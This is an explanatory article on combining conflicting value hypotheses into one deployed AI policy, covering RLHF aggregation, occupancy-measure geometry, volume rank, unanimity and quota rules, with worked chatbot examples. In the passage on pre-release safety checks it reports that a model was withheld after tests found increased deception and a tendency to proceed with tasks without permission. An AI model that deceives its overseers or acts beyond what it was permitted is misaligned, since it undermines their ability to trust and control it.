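# Combining many value hypotheses into one deployed AI policy

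## Many value hypotheses and one deployed policy

Combining value hypotheses is the problem of choosing one behaviour for an AI system when its developer has several conflicting statements of what the system should pursue. The statements may come from a safety team, a regulator, customers or members of the public, or the developer may have written them all itself because it does not know which is right. Work on the problem draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act in ways that bring reward.

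*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives an example in which a developer has two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests; for the lenient version, the rates are 1% and 2%. A safety team will tolerate at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital will tolerate at most 9% refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but the developer can send each conversation to a version at random. If two thirds of conversations go to the strict version, the rates average about 0.47% and 8.7%, which meets both limits (any share between 62.5% and 70% would do). If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, the strict version must handle at least 87.5% of conversations, but the hospital's limit allows at most 70%. No mixture meets all three requirements,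 so the developer has to decide whose requirement goes unmet.

Specifications collected from the public are longer and messier. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate criteria for a chatbot's replies to value-laden prompts, with the option to write their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on balance favoured both a criterion that asks for arguments on both sides and one that asks for a clear, one-sided stance. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out unrequested religious commentary, while another calls for Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues concede that often no single reply could reasonably satisfy every criterion. They still give each reply a single score by adding up the average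 ratings of the criteria it meets, with somewhat more weight for criteria that more people rated. They do not claim that this is the best method.

An earlier account of the same project, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), compared participants' rankings of replies with those of a model instructed to apply the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI accepts that for some disagreements no single default will satisfy everyone.

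Developers usually combine conflicting judgments into one score through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of adjusting a language model after its initial training. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that scores every reply, so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers reply y to reply z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started from. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer y to z, and these are the only two replies, the fitted gap in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether all 100 annotators waver between the replies or 60 firmly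 prefer y and 40 firmly prefer z. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where annotators really disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to aggregating their preferences, and that under idealised conditions it ranks replies as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would.

### The basic terms

A value hypothesis is a function that scores policies according to one candidate account of what the system should pursue. A policy is the rule, possibly randomized, that the deployed system uses to choose its actions. Rival hypotheses cannot all be right if they are guesses at the truth about values, but they can conflict without anyone being mistaken if they are different people's claims on how the system behaves.

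With five hypotheses, every policy has five scores. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a paper on RLHF with several parties, treats estimating each party's scores from data as a statistical task and choosing how to combine them as a normative one. More data on what each party prefers will improve the estimates, but it will not settle how much one party's loss should count against another's gain.

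A lottery is a policy that picks among several options with fixed probabilities, like the routing of two thirds of conversations to the strict chatbot. A lottery's average rate of any outcome, such as harmful replies, is exactly the sum of each version's rate times its share of traffic. Applying the same arithmetic to preferences requires an assumption. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, rely on the standard theory of expected utility, which holds that a person whose preferences over gambles satisfy certain rationality conditions acts as if maximising average utility. The theory doesn't cover a stakeholder who cares about the spread of outcomes as well as their average.

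The acceptance threshold is the lowest score at which a policy counts as acceptable under a hypothesis. If u(j) is the score of option j and x(j) its probability in the lottery, the lottery is acceptable when the sum of x(j) × u(j) reaches the threshold. Choo and colleagues have in mind pre-release checks, where failing one critical test can block deployment however well the system does elsewhere. They suggest that a natural way to set the threshold is for a stakeholder to ask whether the proposal is at least as good as the system that would otherwise run. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, attach a threshold to each requirement for a different reason. In the simplest form of their scheme, performance beyond the threshold gets no extra credit, so a driving system that already imitates people well enough on ordinary roads cannot make up for hitting rare obstacles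 by imitating people even better.

A quota is the fraction of hypotheses under which a policy must be acceptable before the developer may deploy it. A quota of 100% is the unanimity rule, which the strict and lenient chatbots cannot satisfy once the regulator is included. A quota of two thirds can be met in more than one way, since a strict share of 65% satisfies the safety team and the hospital, while 90% satisfies the safety team and the regulator. The quota does not determine which of these shares the developer should choose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua minimise the probability that a randomly drawn requirement goes unmet instead of setting a quota in advance, so the optimisation determines the achievable fraction.

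A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one. A lottery between two policies can beat a third policy that neither beats alone. For example, a third chatbot might have 0.7% harmful replies and 9% refusals. The strict version refuses more and the lenient version does more harm, but an even mixture of the two is better on both counts, with 0.6% harmful replies and 7% refusals. Almost everyone in this literature accepts Pareto optimality as a minimum, but it rarely narrows a developer's choice much, because a great many policies meet it in any real conflict.

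### All policies as one geometric object

So far the options have been a short list of finished versions. To reason about every policy a system could follow, researchers use terms from reinforcement learning. A state is the situation in which the system must act, such as the conversation so far for a chatbot. An action is something the system can do in that state. A reward is a number that a hypothesis assigns to each pair of state and action, and a policy's score under that hypothesis is the average reward it collects. In *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), all hypotheses share the same states, actions and chances of moving from one state to another, and differ only in their rewards.

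A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state-action pair. In a toy example, a chatbot can either answer or refuse each request, and 10% of requests are risky while the rest are harmless. The chatbot answers 20% of the risky requests and 95% of the harmless ones. Under one value hypothesis, each harmless request answered earns 1 point and each risky one answered loses 10.

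| State and action | Share of all requests | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, answer | 0.020 | −10 | −0.200 |
| Risky, refuse | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, answer | 0.855 | 1 | 0.855 |
| Harmless, refuse | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.655 |

The second column is the occupancy measure, and the score is 0.655. In general, if d(s, a) is the share of steps at which the system is in state s and takes action a, the score under hypothesis i is the sum of d(s, a) × R_i(s, a) over all state-action pairs. The rewards are constants, so the score is linear in d. For example, mixing this policy half and half with one that refuses everything, which scores 0, moves each share in the table halfway towards the second policy's share. The score also moves halfway, from 0.655 to 0.3275.

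This is less trivial than the toy makes it look. In most environments what the system does now changes the states it will meet later, and then the score is not a linear function of the policy's action probabilities. The occupancy measure already contains those later effects, which is why linearity returns. (In a common variant, visits count for less the further in the future they lie. The weights again add up to one, and the same formula holds.)

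Alamdari and colleagues give the standard conditions, for long-run averages, under which a list of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The entries must be non-negative and sum to one, and the share of steps spent in each state must equal the share of steps that lead into it. In symbols, for each state s, the sum of d(s, a) over actions a must equal the sum of P(s | s′, a′) × d(s′, a′) over all pairs (s′, a′), where P(s | s′, a′) is the chance of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. These conditions are all linear equations or inequalities. A bounded region defined by finitely many such conditions is a polytope, the general term for polygons, polyhedra and their counterparts in higher dimensions.

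For the toy chatbot, the two risky entries must sum to 0.1 and the two harmless entries to 0.9, so two numbers remain free and the polytope is a rectangle. Its corners are the four deterministic policies: answer everything, refuse everything, answer only harmless requests, and answer only risky ones. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states that, in general, the set of occupancy measures consists of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures and all weighted averages of them. With |S| states and |A| actions, the set lies in a space of |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions. Dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers a policy from a point in the set. For harmless requests, the toy chatbot's entry for answering is 0.855 out of 0.9, so it answers 95% of them.

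A lottery over policies is therefore a point in the same polytope. The simplest way to run one is to draw a policy at the start and follow it throughout. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this construction for finite mixtures of deterministic policies. A system could also randomise at every step. For discounted problems, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites the result that any policy has a counterpart with the same occupancy measure that randomises over actions based only on the current state. The two policies therefore score the same under every hypothesis. A user might still notice the difference, since a chatbot that draws once could be strict all day, while one that randomises at every step could be strict on one request and lenient on the next.

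Several later results depend on this picture. Under a single hypothesis, finding the best policy is a linear program that maximises a linear function over a polytope, and at least one corner is always optimal. An acceptance threshold cuts the polytope with a flat surface and keeps one side. The policies acceptable under several hypotheses at once therefore form a smaller polytope, possibly empty. A developer who knows the rewards and the environment can efficiently check whether it is empty.

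Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the map from a neural network's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex. Sending a share of traffic to each of two networks averages their behaviour, but averaging their weights generally does not. Training by small steps through parameter space may also stop at a local optimum, even when the problem on the polytope is easy.

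### Volume rank

Voting rules need rankings, but a polytope contains infinitely many policies. Between any two scores that policies attain there are always others, so "third best" has no clear meaning. Ranking only the deterministic policies at the corners does not help much, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Alamdari and colleagues test on a simulated inspection problem with 243 states and 6 actions, which has 6^243 deterministic policies, or roughly 10^189.

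Their solution is to measure instead of count. For hypothesis i and score v, the volume rank F_i(v) is the share of all possible policies, by volume of the polytope, that score v or less:

F_i(v) = volume of {policies with score at most v under hypothesis i} ÷ volume of {all policies}

Equivalently, F_i(v) is the probability that a policy drawn uniformly at random from the polytope scores no higher than v. In the toy chatbot, a random policy answers some share of risky requests and some share of harmless ones, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. About 96.7% of such policies score 0.655 or less, so the example policy has a volume rank of 0.967.

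A policy's volume rank does not depend on the units in which a hypothesis is written. Doubling every reward and adding 7 changes the policy's score from 0.655 to 8.31, but the same policies still score below it, so its volume rank stays at 0.967. This matters because rescaling does not change how a hypothesis ranks policies and lotteries, so anyone who infers a reward function from a person's choices cannot tell the original from a rescaled copy. A more permissive hypothesis, which deducts 1 point for a risky answer instead of 10, gives the same policy a score of 0.835 and a volume rank of 0.977. Comparing 0.655 with 0.835 is hard to defend because nobody has established that a point means the same under both hypotheses. The two volume ranks are at least shares of the same set of policies.

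Ranks also depend on how the developer describes the options. If the developer lists two wordings of a refusal as separate actions, the chatbot's useful behaviour does not change, but a policy drawn at random now refuses more often. Fewer random policies then do well under the first hypothesis, and the example policy's rank rises from 0.967 to 0.989. A high rank can also be easy to achieve. Most points in the polytope represent chatbots that nobody would build, so beating 97% of them is weaker evidence of a good policy than it sounds.

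Exact volumes take a lot of computation in high dimensions, though good randomised approximations exist. For the inspection problem, Alamdari and colleagues drew 500,000 random policies, scored them under each reward function and fitted a smooth curve to the results. This took under two hours per instance on 20 parallel processes. They say that going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions needs better algorithms. A language model is far outside that range because every possible conversation is a state. For such systems, volume rank is currently useful for reasoning about rules or applying them to a heavily simplified model.

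### Five hypotheses and three policies

Suppose a developer has five value hypotheses and three finished policies, A, B and C. Under each hypothesis, scores run from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best.

| Policy | Hyp. 1 | Hyp. 2 | Hyp. 3 | Hyp. 4 | Hyp. 5 | Sum | Scores of 0.6 or more | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3 of 5 | 0.2 |
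| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 4 of 5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 of 5 | 0.5 |

Pareto optimality eliminates none of the three policies. A is the best of them under hypotheses 1 to 3, B under hypothesis 4 and C under hypothesis 5, and no lottery over any two of them matches the third under all five hypotheses. The developer needs a further principle to choose among them, and reasonable principles lead to different choices.

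Adding up the scores selects A, with a total of 3.4 against 2.9 and 2.5 for the other two policies. Requiring a score of at least 0.6 under at least four fifths of the hypotheses selects B, even though B also has the lowest single score in the table. Choosing the policy with the highest worst score selects C, which scores below 0.6 under every hypothesis.

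## Requiring that every hypothesis finds the policy acceptable

The unanimity rule rejects any policy that fails under even one value hypothesis, however well it scores under the others. The rule cannot settle the choice among policies A, B and C until someone sets the thresholds for an acceptable score, and the result depends a good deal on who sets them and how.

### The case for a veto

The best argument for the rule is that it doesn't require comparing different people's scores, so nobody has to decide whether a point lost by the hospital matters as much as a point gained by the regulator. Each stakeholder judges a proposal against a minimum on their own scale. If they multiply all their scores and their threshold by ten, they still accept the same proposals. Choo and colleagues compare the thresholds to participation constraints in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs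 rules for markets and auctions. A participation constraint requires that each party do at least as well inside the arrangement as outside it.

The rule also matches the pre-release checks that organisations already run on high-stakes systems. Choo and colleagues cite the 2025 versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, along with the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to alignment tests that found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go ahead with tasks without permission. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* nevertheless describes the model as better at long tasks and at writing. The model had missed OpenAI's own standards, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils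 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Such checks resemble a unanimity rule because failing one can block a release, but they cover a narrower range of views because one organisation writes them all.

Developers can also build a threshold into training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) studies a form of RLHF that maximises expected helpfulness subject to a floor, b, on expected harmlessness. Its two algorithms train the policy on helpfulness + λ × (harmlessness − b), raising the multiplier λ while the policy is below the floor and lowering it while the policy is above. Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, the developer chooses only the floor, and training finds the weight. Liu and colleagues prove that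 both algorithms converge on the most helpful policy that meets the floor, provided some policy scores strictly above it. The proofs cover policies with a separate parameter for every pair of state and action, so they don't carry over directly to language models.

A third advantage is that a failed search for unanimity reveals that the available options are inadequate, and it can also show where the conflict lies. Maximising a sum never reveals this, because some option always scores highest, even if every option is bad. By Helly's theorem, a classical result about convex sets, if no lottery over m options satisfies everyone, then some group of at most m stakeholders cannot agree among themselves. The strict and lenient chatbots are two options, so the conflict can be traced to at most two stakeholders. In this case, the hospital and the regulator accept no common mixture, regardless of the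 safety team's limit. The developer now knows that no mixture of these two versions will work, and that it should build a third version or talk to the hospital and the regulator. Choo and colleagues show that their algorithms can identify such a group without asking any further questions.

### Acceptance regions as halfspaces

Stakeholder i accepts the lottery x = (x₁, …, xₘ) if the average score u_i·x is at least the threshold τ_i, where u_i lists the stakeholder's scores for the m options.

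With three options, the possible lotteries form a triangle with one option at each corner. The line u_i·x = τ_i cuts the triangle, and stakeholder i accepts every lottery on one side of it, a region called a halfspace. A lottery is unanimously acceptable if it lies in every stakeholder's halfspace. A developer who knows all the scores and thresholds can find such a lottery, or prove that none exists, by solving a linear program.

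Choo and colleagues give an example with three stakeholders and three options.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold | Average under (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders. Stakeholder 2 rejects option 1, stakeholder 3 rejects option 2 and stakeholder 1 rejects option 3. But all three accept a lottery that picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15.

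Because the probabilities sum to one, the three requirements can be simplified. Stakeholder 1 wants option 1 to be at least as likely as option 3. Stakeholder 3 wants option 3 at least 12.5% of the time. Stakeholder 2, who mainly wants option 2, requires that 8x₁ + 5x₃ be no more than 3. The lotteries that meet all three requirements form a small triangle inside the triangle of all possible lotteries, and they all give option 2 a probability between about 54% and 75%.

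The same table shows why it helps that the rule ignores scales. Adding up the scores would select option 2, with a total of 1.8 against 1.7 for option 3 and 1.4 for option 1. If stakeholder 3 had written the same preferences on a scale ten times as long, option 3 would win with 10.7 against 3.6 for option 2, but the small triangle would stay where it is.

### Finding a lottery with yes-or-no questions

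Stakeholders rarely provide a complete table of scores. Choo and colleagues therefore assume that the developer can only ask a stakeholder whether a proposed lottery is acceptable. They study how many such questions it takes to find a lottery that everyone accepts or to show that none exists.

To learn one stakeholder's requirement, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. It asks about each option on its own. A stakeholder who accepts all of them will accept every lottery, because an average of acceptable scores is acceptable. One who rejects all of them will reject every lottery, and the search is over.
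2. Otherwise it picks one rejected and one accepted option and asks about mixtures of the two. As the accepted option's share grows, the answer switches from no to yes exactly once. Binary search finds the turning point by halving the remaining interval with each question.
3. It repeats this on other pairs until it has m − 1 turning points, which are enough to fix the position of the cut.

This takes a lot of work, so the algorithm does it only for people who object. It keeps a list of the requirements learned so far, proposes a lottery that meets them, and presents it to the remaining stakeholders one by one. When someone objects, it learns that person's requirement and proposes another lottery. It stops when nobody objects or when no lottery meets all the listed requirements.

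On the three-stakeholder example, the algorithm needs three proposals. Among permitted lotteries, it chooses the one that gives option 1 the largest possible share, then option 2, and so on, so it first proposes option 1 alone. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 2 objects. Two binary searches show that stakeholder 2 needs at least 62.5% of option 2 when the rest is option 1, and at least 40% when the rest is option 3. This gives the requirement 1.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ 1, which is equivalent to the earlier condition. The second proposal, 37.5% option 1 and 62.5% option 2, is rejected by stakeholder 3, who needs at least 12.5% of option 3. The third proposal is roughly (0.297, 0.578, 0.125), and stakeholder 1 accepts it.

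That takes 43 questions, compared with 57 for learning all three requirements, because the algorithm never has to learn stakeholder 1's requirement. The resulting lottery differs from the one in the table and sits at a corner of the small triangle, where stakeholders 2 and 3 get exactly their minimum and stakeholder 1 gets the surplus. The algorithm reaches this corner because of the order in which the developer happened to list the options. The unanimity rule doesn't favour that corner over any other point in the triangle, so a developer who cares how people share the surplus needs a second rule.

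With n stakeholders and scores given in steps of ε, learning everyone's requirement takes on the order of nm log(1/ε) questions. The adaptive algorithm's worst case is slightly higher, at n² + nm log(1/ε), because it may have to check with each remaining stakeholder after every new proposal. It saves questions when only a few requirements constrain the choice.

Choo and colleagues also give a randomized version for cases with many stakeholders (n) and few options (m). In each round, the algorithm samples 16(m − 1)² stakeholders (64 if there are three options), learns their requirements and puts a proposal to everyone. It then doubles the sampling weight of each person who objected, so the people whose requirements matter soon turn up in the sample. The expected number of questions is on the order of nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) × m log(1/ε). When n is much larger than m³ log n, the algorithm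 learns only a small fraction of the requirements, but its answer is always correct.

Any method must question nearly every stakeholder, because each has a veto and anyone the developer doesn't ask might object. An algorithm that is always right needs, in the worst case, on the order of (n − k) + (k − 1) log(1/ε) questions, where k is the smaller of n and m. Even a single stakeholder can require a number of questions proportional to m. The search can be much shorter if the developer starts from a promising lottery, perhaps one from the last deployment. If everyone accepts it, the search ends after n questions.

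### Precision and unreliable answers

These guarantees depend on scores and thresholds coming in steps of ε. Suppose one stakeholder accepts any lottery that gives option 1 a probability of at least t, another accepts any that gives it at most t, and t can be any real number. Only a probability of exactly t satisfies both. A finite series of yes-or-no answers can distinguish only countably many values of t, but there are uncountably many, so no algorithm that always stops can always be right.

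With steps of 0.1, every turning point is a fraction with a denominator of at most 10, and any two such fractions differ by at least 0.01. Eight halvings narrow the interval to less than 0.005, so it can contain only one of these fractions, such as 5/8 for stakeholder 2. Steps of 0.01 need only 15 halvings.

Coarse steps can still mislead if they are rounded from finer preferences. Choo and colleagues show that when rounding moves each score and threshold by at most ε, a lottery that passes on the rounded numbers may fall short of someone's true threshold by up to 2ε. In the example, (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) clears the thresholds by between 0.02 and 0.04. If the numbers in the table were rounded with errors of up to 0.1, the lottery could fall short by up to 0.2, so clearing the rounded thresholds would be little evidence that it meets the true ones.

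A harder problem is that people do not answer this consistently. Few reviewers could say reliably whether they would accept 62.5% but not 62.1%, and one wrong answer early in a binary search makes it search the wrong half from then on. Liu and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which an evaluator is more likely to call a conversation harmless the further it is above the floor, with even odds at the floor, so repeated answers help estimate the margin. Choo and colleagues leave noisy answers to future work. For now, their algorithms seem best suited to stakeholders whose answers come from a fixed test. A hospital that can measure the refusal rate and compare it with its 9% limit will answer consistently, but it could also tell the developer that limit directly.

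### The five hypotheses under a common threshold

If the developer sets the same threshold for all five hypotheses in the running example, the highest threshold that any lottery over the three policies can meet is 0.5. This is because C has the best score under hypothesis 5, at 0.5, so no lottery can average more under that hypothesis. Only choosing C with certainty meets this threshold.

At a threshold of 0.6, no solution exists. Hypothesis 5 alone is enough to show this, because all three policies and every mixture of them fail under it.

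At a threshold of 0.4, the developer has some choice of policy. A lottery of one third A and two thirds C scores about 0.67 under hypotheses 1 to 3 and exactly 0.4 under hypotheses 4 and 5. Its scores sum to 2.8, compared with 2.5 for C alone, and no other acceptable lottery has a higher sum. For a common threshold t between 0.2 and 0.5, the highest attainable sum is 4 − 3t. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 therefore raises that sum by 0.3, with all of the gain coming under the first three hypotheses.

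The failure at 0.6 results from the limited set of policies available. A score of 1 represents the best possible policy under a hypothesis, so a policy that does better under hypothesis 5 is possible in principle, but the developer has not built it. A fourth policy, D, might score 1 under hypothesis 5 and 0.55 under each of the others. D alone would miss the threshold under four hypotheses, but a lottery of 40% B and 60% D would pass, with a score of 0.61 under the first four and 0.64 under the fifth.

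### Blocking

Critics object that one stakeholder can block everything. At a threshold of 0.6, hypothesis 5 alone prevents the release of policy B, which is acceptable under the other four. The problem gets worse as the list grows, because each new hypothesis can only shrink the set of acceptable lotteries. As a rough illustration, if a policy had an independent 95% chance of meeting each threshold, it would have about a 0.6% chance of meeting a hundred of them.

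Reasonable demands can also rule out every policy. In a second example from Choo and colleagues, there are two options, each valued by only one of two stakeholders, and each stakeholder wants their own option chosen at least 60% of the time. These demands add up to 120%, so no policy can meet both.

Supporters can reply that a threshold marks the least a person will tolerate, and that a safety check is meant to stop releases. This is a good answer for the safety team's cap on harmful replies. It is weaker as a general defence, because when nothing passes, either the old system keeps running or nobody gets a system at all. Both outcomes leave the people the new policy would have helped worse off, and they cannot veto inaction. The rule therefore looks most reasonable when there are few hypotheses and each guards against a serious harm, and much less reasonable for deciding whether a chatbot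 should argue one side of an economic question. Satisfying as many stakeholders as possible would avoid the deadlock, but finding the lottery that achieves this is computationally hard even when every score is known.

### Acceptable compared with what

A threshold needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Choo and colleagues mention the system currently in production, a previously approved policy, and a conservative fallback as possible baselines. If the baseline is one of the candidate policies, at least one candidate is sure to pass, so there can be no deadlock in the strict sense.

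Setting each threshold at the running policy's score under that hypothesis may be no better. Whichever of A, B and C came first stays, because every move away from it lowers the score under some hypothesis. If C is running, all five thresholds are 0.5 and only C passes. If A is running, hypotheses 1 to 3 have thresholds of 1 and only A passes. If B is running, hypothesis 4 has a threshold of 0.7 and only B passes. A lower-scoring baseline leaves more options. For example, if the baseline were an older system that scored 0.4 under every hypothesis, the lottery of one third A and two thirds C would pass.

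A status-quo baseline is easier to defend when stakeholders once agreed to the current system, or when the alternative to a deal really is no deployment. It is hard to defend when the current system neglects someone. If that system scores 0.1 under a hypothesis, the hypothesis gets a threshold of 0.1, and its holder cannot use the rule to ask for more. Letting stakeholders choose their own thresholds avoids this, but Choo and colleagues set aside the possibility that people will overstate what they need.

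The baseline also limits the claim that unanimity avoids comparing scales, which holds when each person sets their own threshold. A developer that wrote all five hypotheses itself has nobody to ask, and if it applies a threshold of 0.6 to all of them, it assumes that 0.6 is equally adequate under each. Running every scale from the worst possible policy to the best does not justify that assumption, because the worst policy might be a nuisance under one hypothesis and a disaster under another. A score of 0.2 would then be tolerable under the first and alarming under the second.

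### Averages and single outcomes

A policy with an acceptable expected score can still produce an outcome that no one would accept. The lottery of one third A and two thirds C averages 0.4 under hypotheses 4 and 5, but A scores only 0.2 under both. If the developer draws once at launch, the system has a one-in-three chance of scoring 0.2 under those hypotheses for as long as it is in service. Choo and colleagues suggest routing 90% of traffic to a capable but risky model and 10% to a robust fallback. This lowers the average risk, but a user routed to the risky model faces the same danger as before.

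Liu and colleagues' floor has the same weakness, since only expected harmlessness must reach b and individual conversations may fall well below b. Their averages also discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm 100 steps into an interaction counts for about 37% as much as the same harm at the start.

A developer can fix much of this while keeping the linear program. If a stakeholder finds some option intolerable, the developer can require its probability to be zero, which is a linear condition. In the running example, banning any policy that scores below 0.3 under at least one hypothesis leaves only C. Less drastically, the developer can limit how often a bad outcome occurs, as the safety team does when it caps harmful replies at 0.5%. The frequency of harm is still an average over conversations, but excellent answers in other conversations cannot offset it.

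Some objections to randomness cannot be expressed as halfspaces. A hospital might accept either the strict chatbot or the lenient one, but refuse a service that switches between them because its staff need to know what to expect. The algorithm would check each version separately, find both acceptable, and therefore treat every mixture of them as acceptable to the hospital.

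## Requiring acceptable performance under a set fraction of the hypotheses

The quota rule lets a developer deploy a policy that falls short under some hypotheses if it is acceptable under enough of the others. At a threshold of 0.6, every mixture of policies A, B and C fails under hypothesis 5. With a quota of four fifths, the developer can leave out hypothesis 5 and look for a mixture that scores at least 0.6 under the other four.

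Many lotteries meet the quota. B qualifies on its own, a mixture of A and B qualifies if A's share is at most 20%, and a mixture of B and C qualifies if B's share is at least half. Of the qualifying lotteries, 20% A and 80% B has the highest total score, 3.0. It scores 0.76 under each of hypotheses 1 to 3, exactly 0.6 under hypothesis 4 and 0.12 under hypothesis 5. To choose it over the others, the developer needs a second principle in addition to the quota, in this case maximizing the total score.

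### Two versions of the rule

A developer can fix the threshold and look for the policy that meets it under the largest fraction of hypotheses, or fix the fraction and look for the highest threshold that some policy meets under at least that fraction. One table gives both answers for the running example.

| Hypotheses included | Highest score a policy can guarantee under them | Policy |
|---|---|---|
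| 3 of 5 | 1.0 | A |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7 | B |
| 5 of 5 | 0.5 | C |

If the developer fixes the fraction at four fifths, it gets B and a guarantee of 0.7. If it fixes the threshold at 0.8, it can meet that threshold under at most three of the five hypotheses.

Researchers who study decisions under uncertainty call the version with a fixed fraction the percentile criterion, and they usually credit it to Delage and Mannor, who published it in 2010. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, write it as a choice of a policy and a number y that makes y as large as possible, subject to

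P(score ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

δ is the probability of falling short of y that the developer will tolerate. Setting δ to 0 maximises the worst case, setting it to 0.5 maximises the median, and 0.05 is a common choice. A stakeholder who finds y too low can ask for more data or a different approach before the policy is deployed.

Behzadian and colleagues address uncertainty about how the environment behaves, but the same formula works for uncertainty about values. The hypotheses can have unequal weights. Suppose the developer gives hypothesis 5 a 40% chance of being right and each of the others 15%. B then has only a 60% chance of reaching 0.7. An 80% quota has to include hypothesis 5, and the best policy becomes C.

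Like the unanimity rule, the fixed-threshold version avoids comparing scales if stakeholders set their own thresholds. The percentile criterion requires comparing them, because the guaranteed score y is a single number that applies to every hypothesis. Tripling hypothesis 4's scores, for example, would raise the best guarantee under a four-fifths quota from 0.7 to about 0.93 and shift the choice from B to a lottery that picks A with 78% probability. The percentile criterion therefore suits a developer that is unsure which of several reward functions is right but measures them all in the same unit. It is harder to justify for stakeholders whose scales are unrelated.

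### Why leave any hypothesis out

The main advantage of a quota is that one extreme or badly written hypothesis cannot block a release. In the earlier illustration with a hundred independent thresholds, requiring the policy to meet only 90 of them raises its chance of passing from about 0.6% to about 99%. Real requirements are not independent, but a long list is likely to contain some that no policy can meet together, such as the CoVal criteria that call for both a balanced and a one-sided answer on basic income.

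The quota rule also prevents surplus under one hypothesis from offsetting failure under another. A's total is 0.5 higher than B's. A gains 0.9 in total under hypotheses 1 to 3, where B already scores 0.7 on each, and 0.1 under hypothesis 5, but loses 0.5 under hypothesis 4. With a threshold of 0.6, the gain under the first three hypotheses doesn't count, and the loss under hypothesis 4 puts A below the threshold. This is an advantage only if the threshold marks the point at which a policy is good enough. If A's extra 0.3 under hypothesis 1 came from diagnosing more illnesses correctly, most people would want it to count.

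### Sampling requirements from a larger population

Any written list of requirements is incomplete. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the list as a sample from a larger population of requirements and ask whether a policy that meets the listed ones will also meet the rest. They call their framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

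Each requirement has a loss function ℓ (a score for which lower is better), a distribution D of situations in which to test it, and a threshold τ. A policy h violates the requirement if its average loss exceeds the threshold. If T is the probability distribution over requirements, the aim is to find the policy that minimises

P[ average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ], for a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) drawn at random from T

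This applies the quota rule with fixed thresholds to a population instead of a list. Because the developer chooses T, they can give a requirement about avoiding collisions a large weight even if hazards are rare on ordinary roads.

To check a finished policy, the developer draws N new requirements and tests the policy on k fresh examples of each. It records by how much the average loss exceeds each threshold (zero if it doesn't), squares these excesses and averages them. It then does the same with requirements from the training list and subtracts the result. The difference estimates how much worse the policy does on new requirements than on those it trained on. When losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the estimate is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

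N = 8 ln(4/δ) ÷ ε² and k = 1 ÷ ε, both rounded up

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the developer needs N = 3,506 new requirements with k = 10 examples each, and another 35,060 examples on the training requirements.

That much testing gives only a fairly loose guarantee. A policy that missed every new requirement by 0.3 would have an average squared excess of only 0.09, so the test might not distinguish it from a policy that met them all. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give an estimator that combines many rough assessments with a few precise ones and needs fewer examples in total. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least some multiple of 1/ε² requirements.

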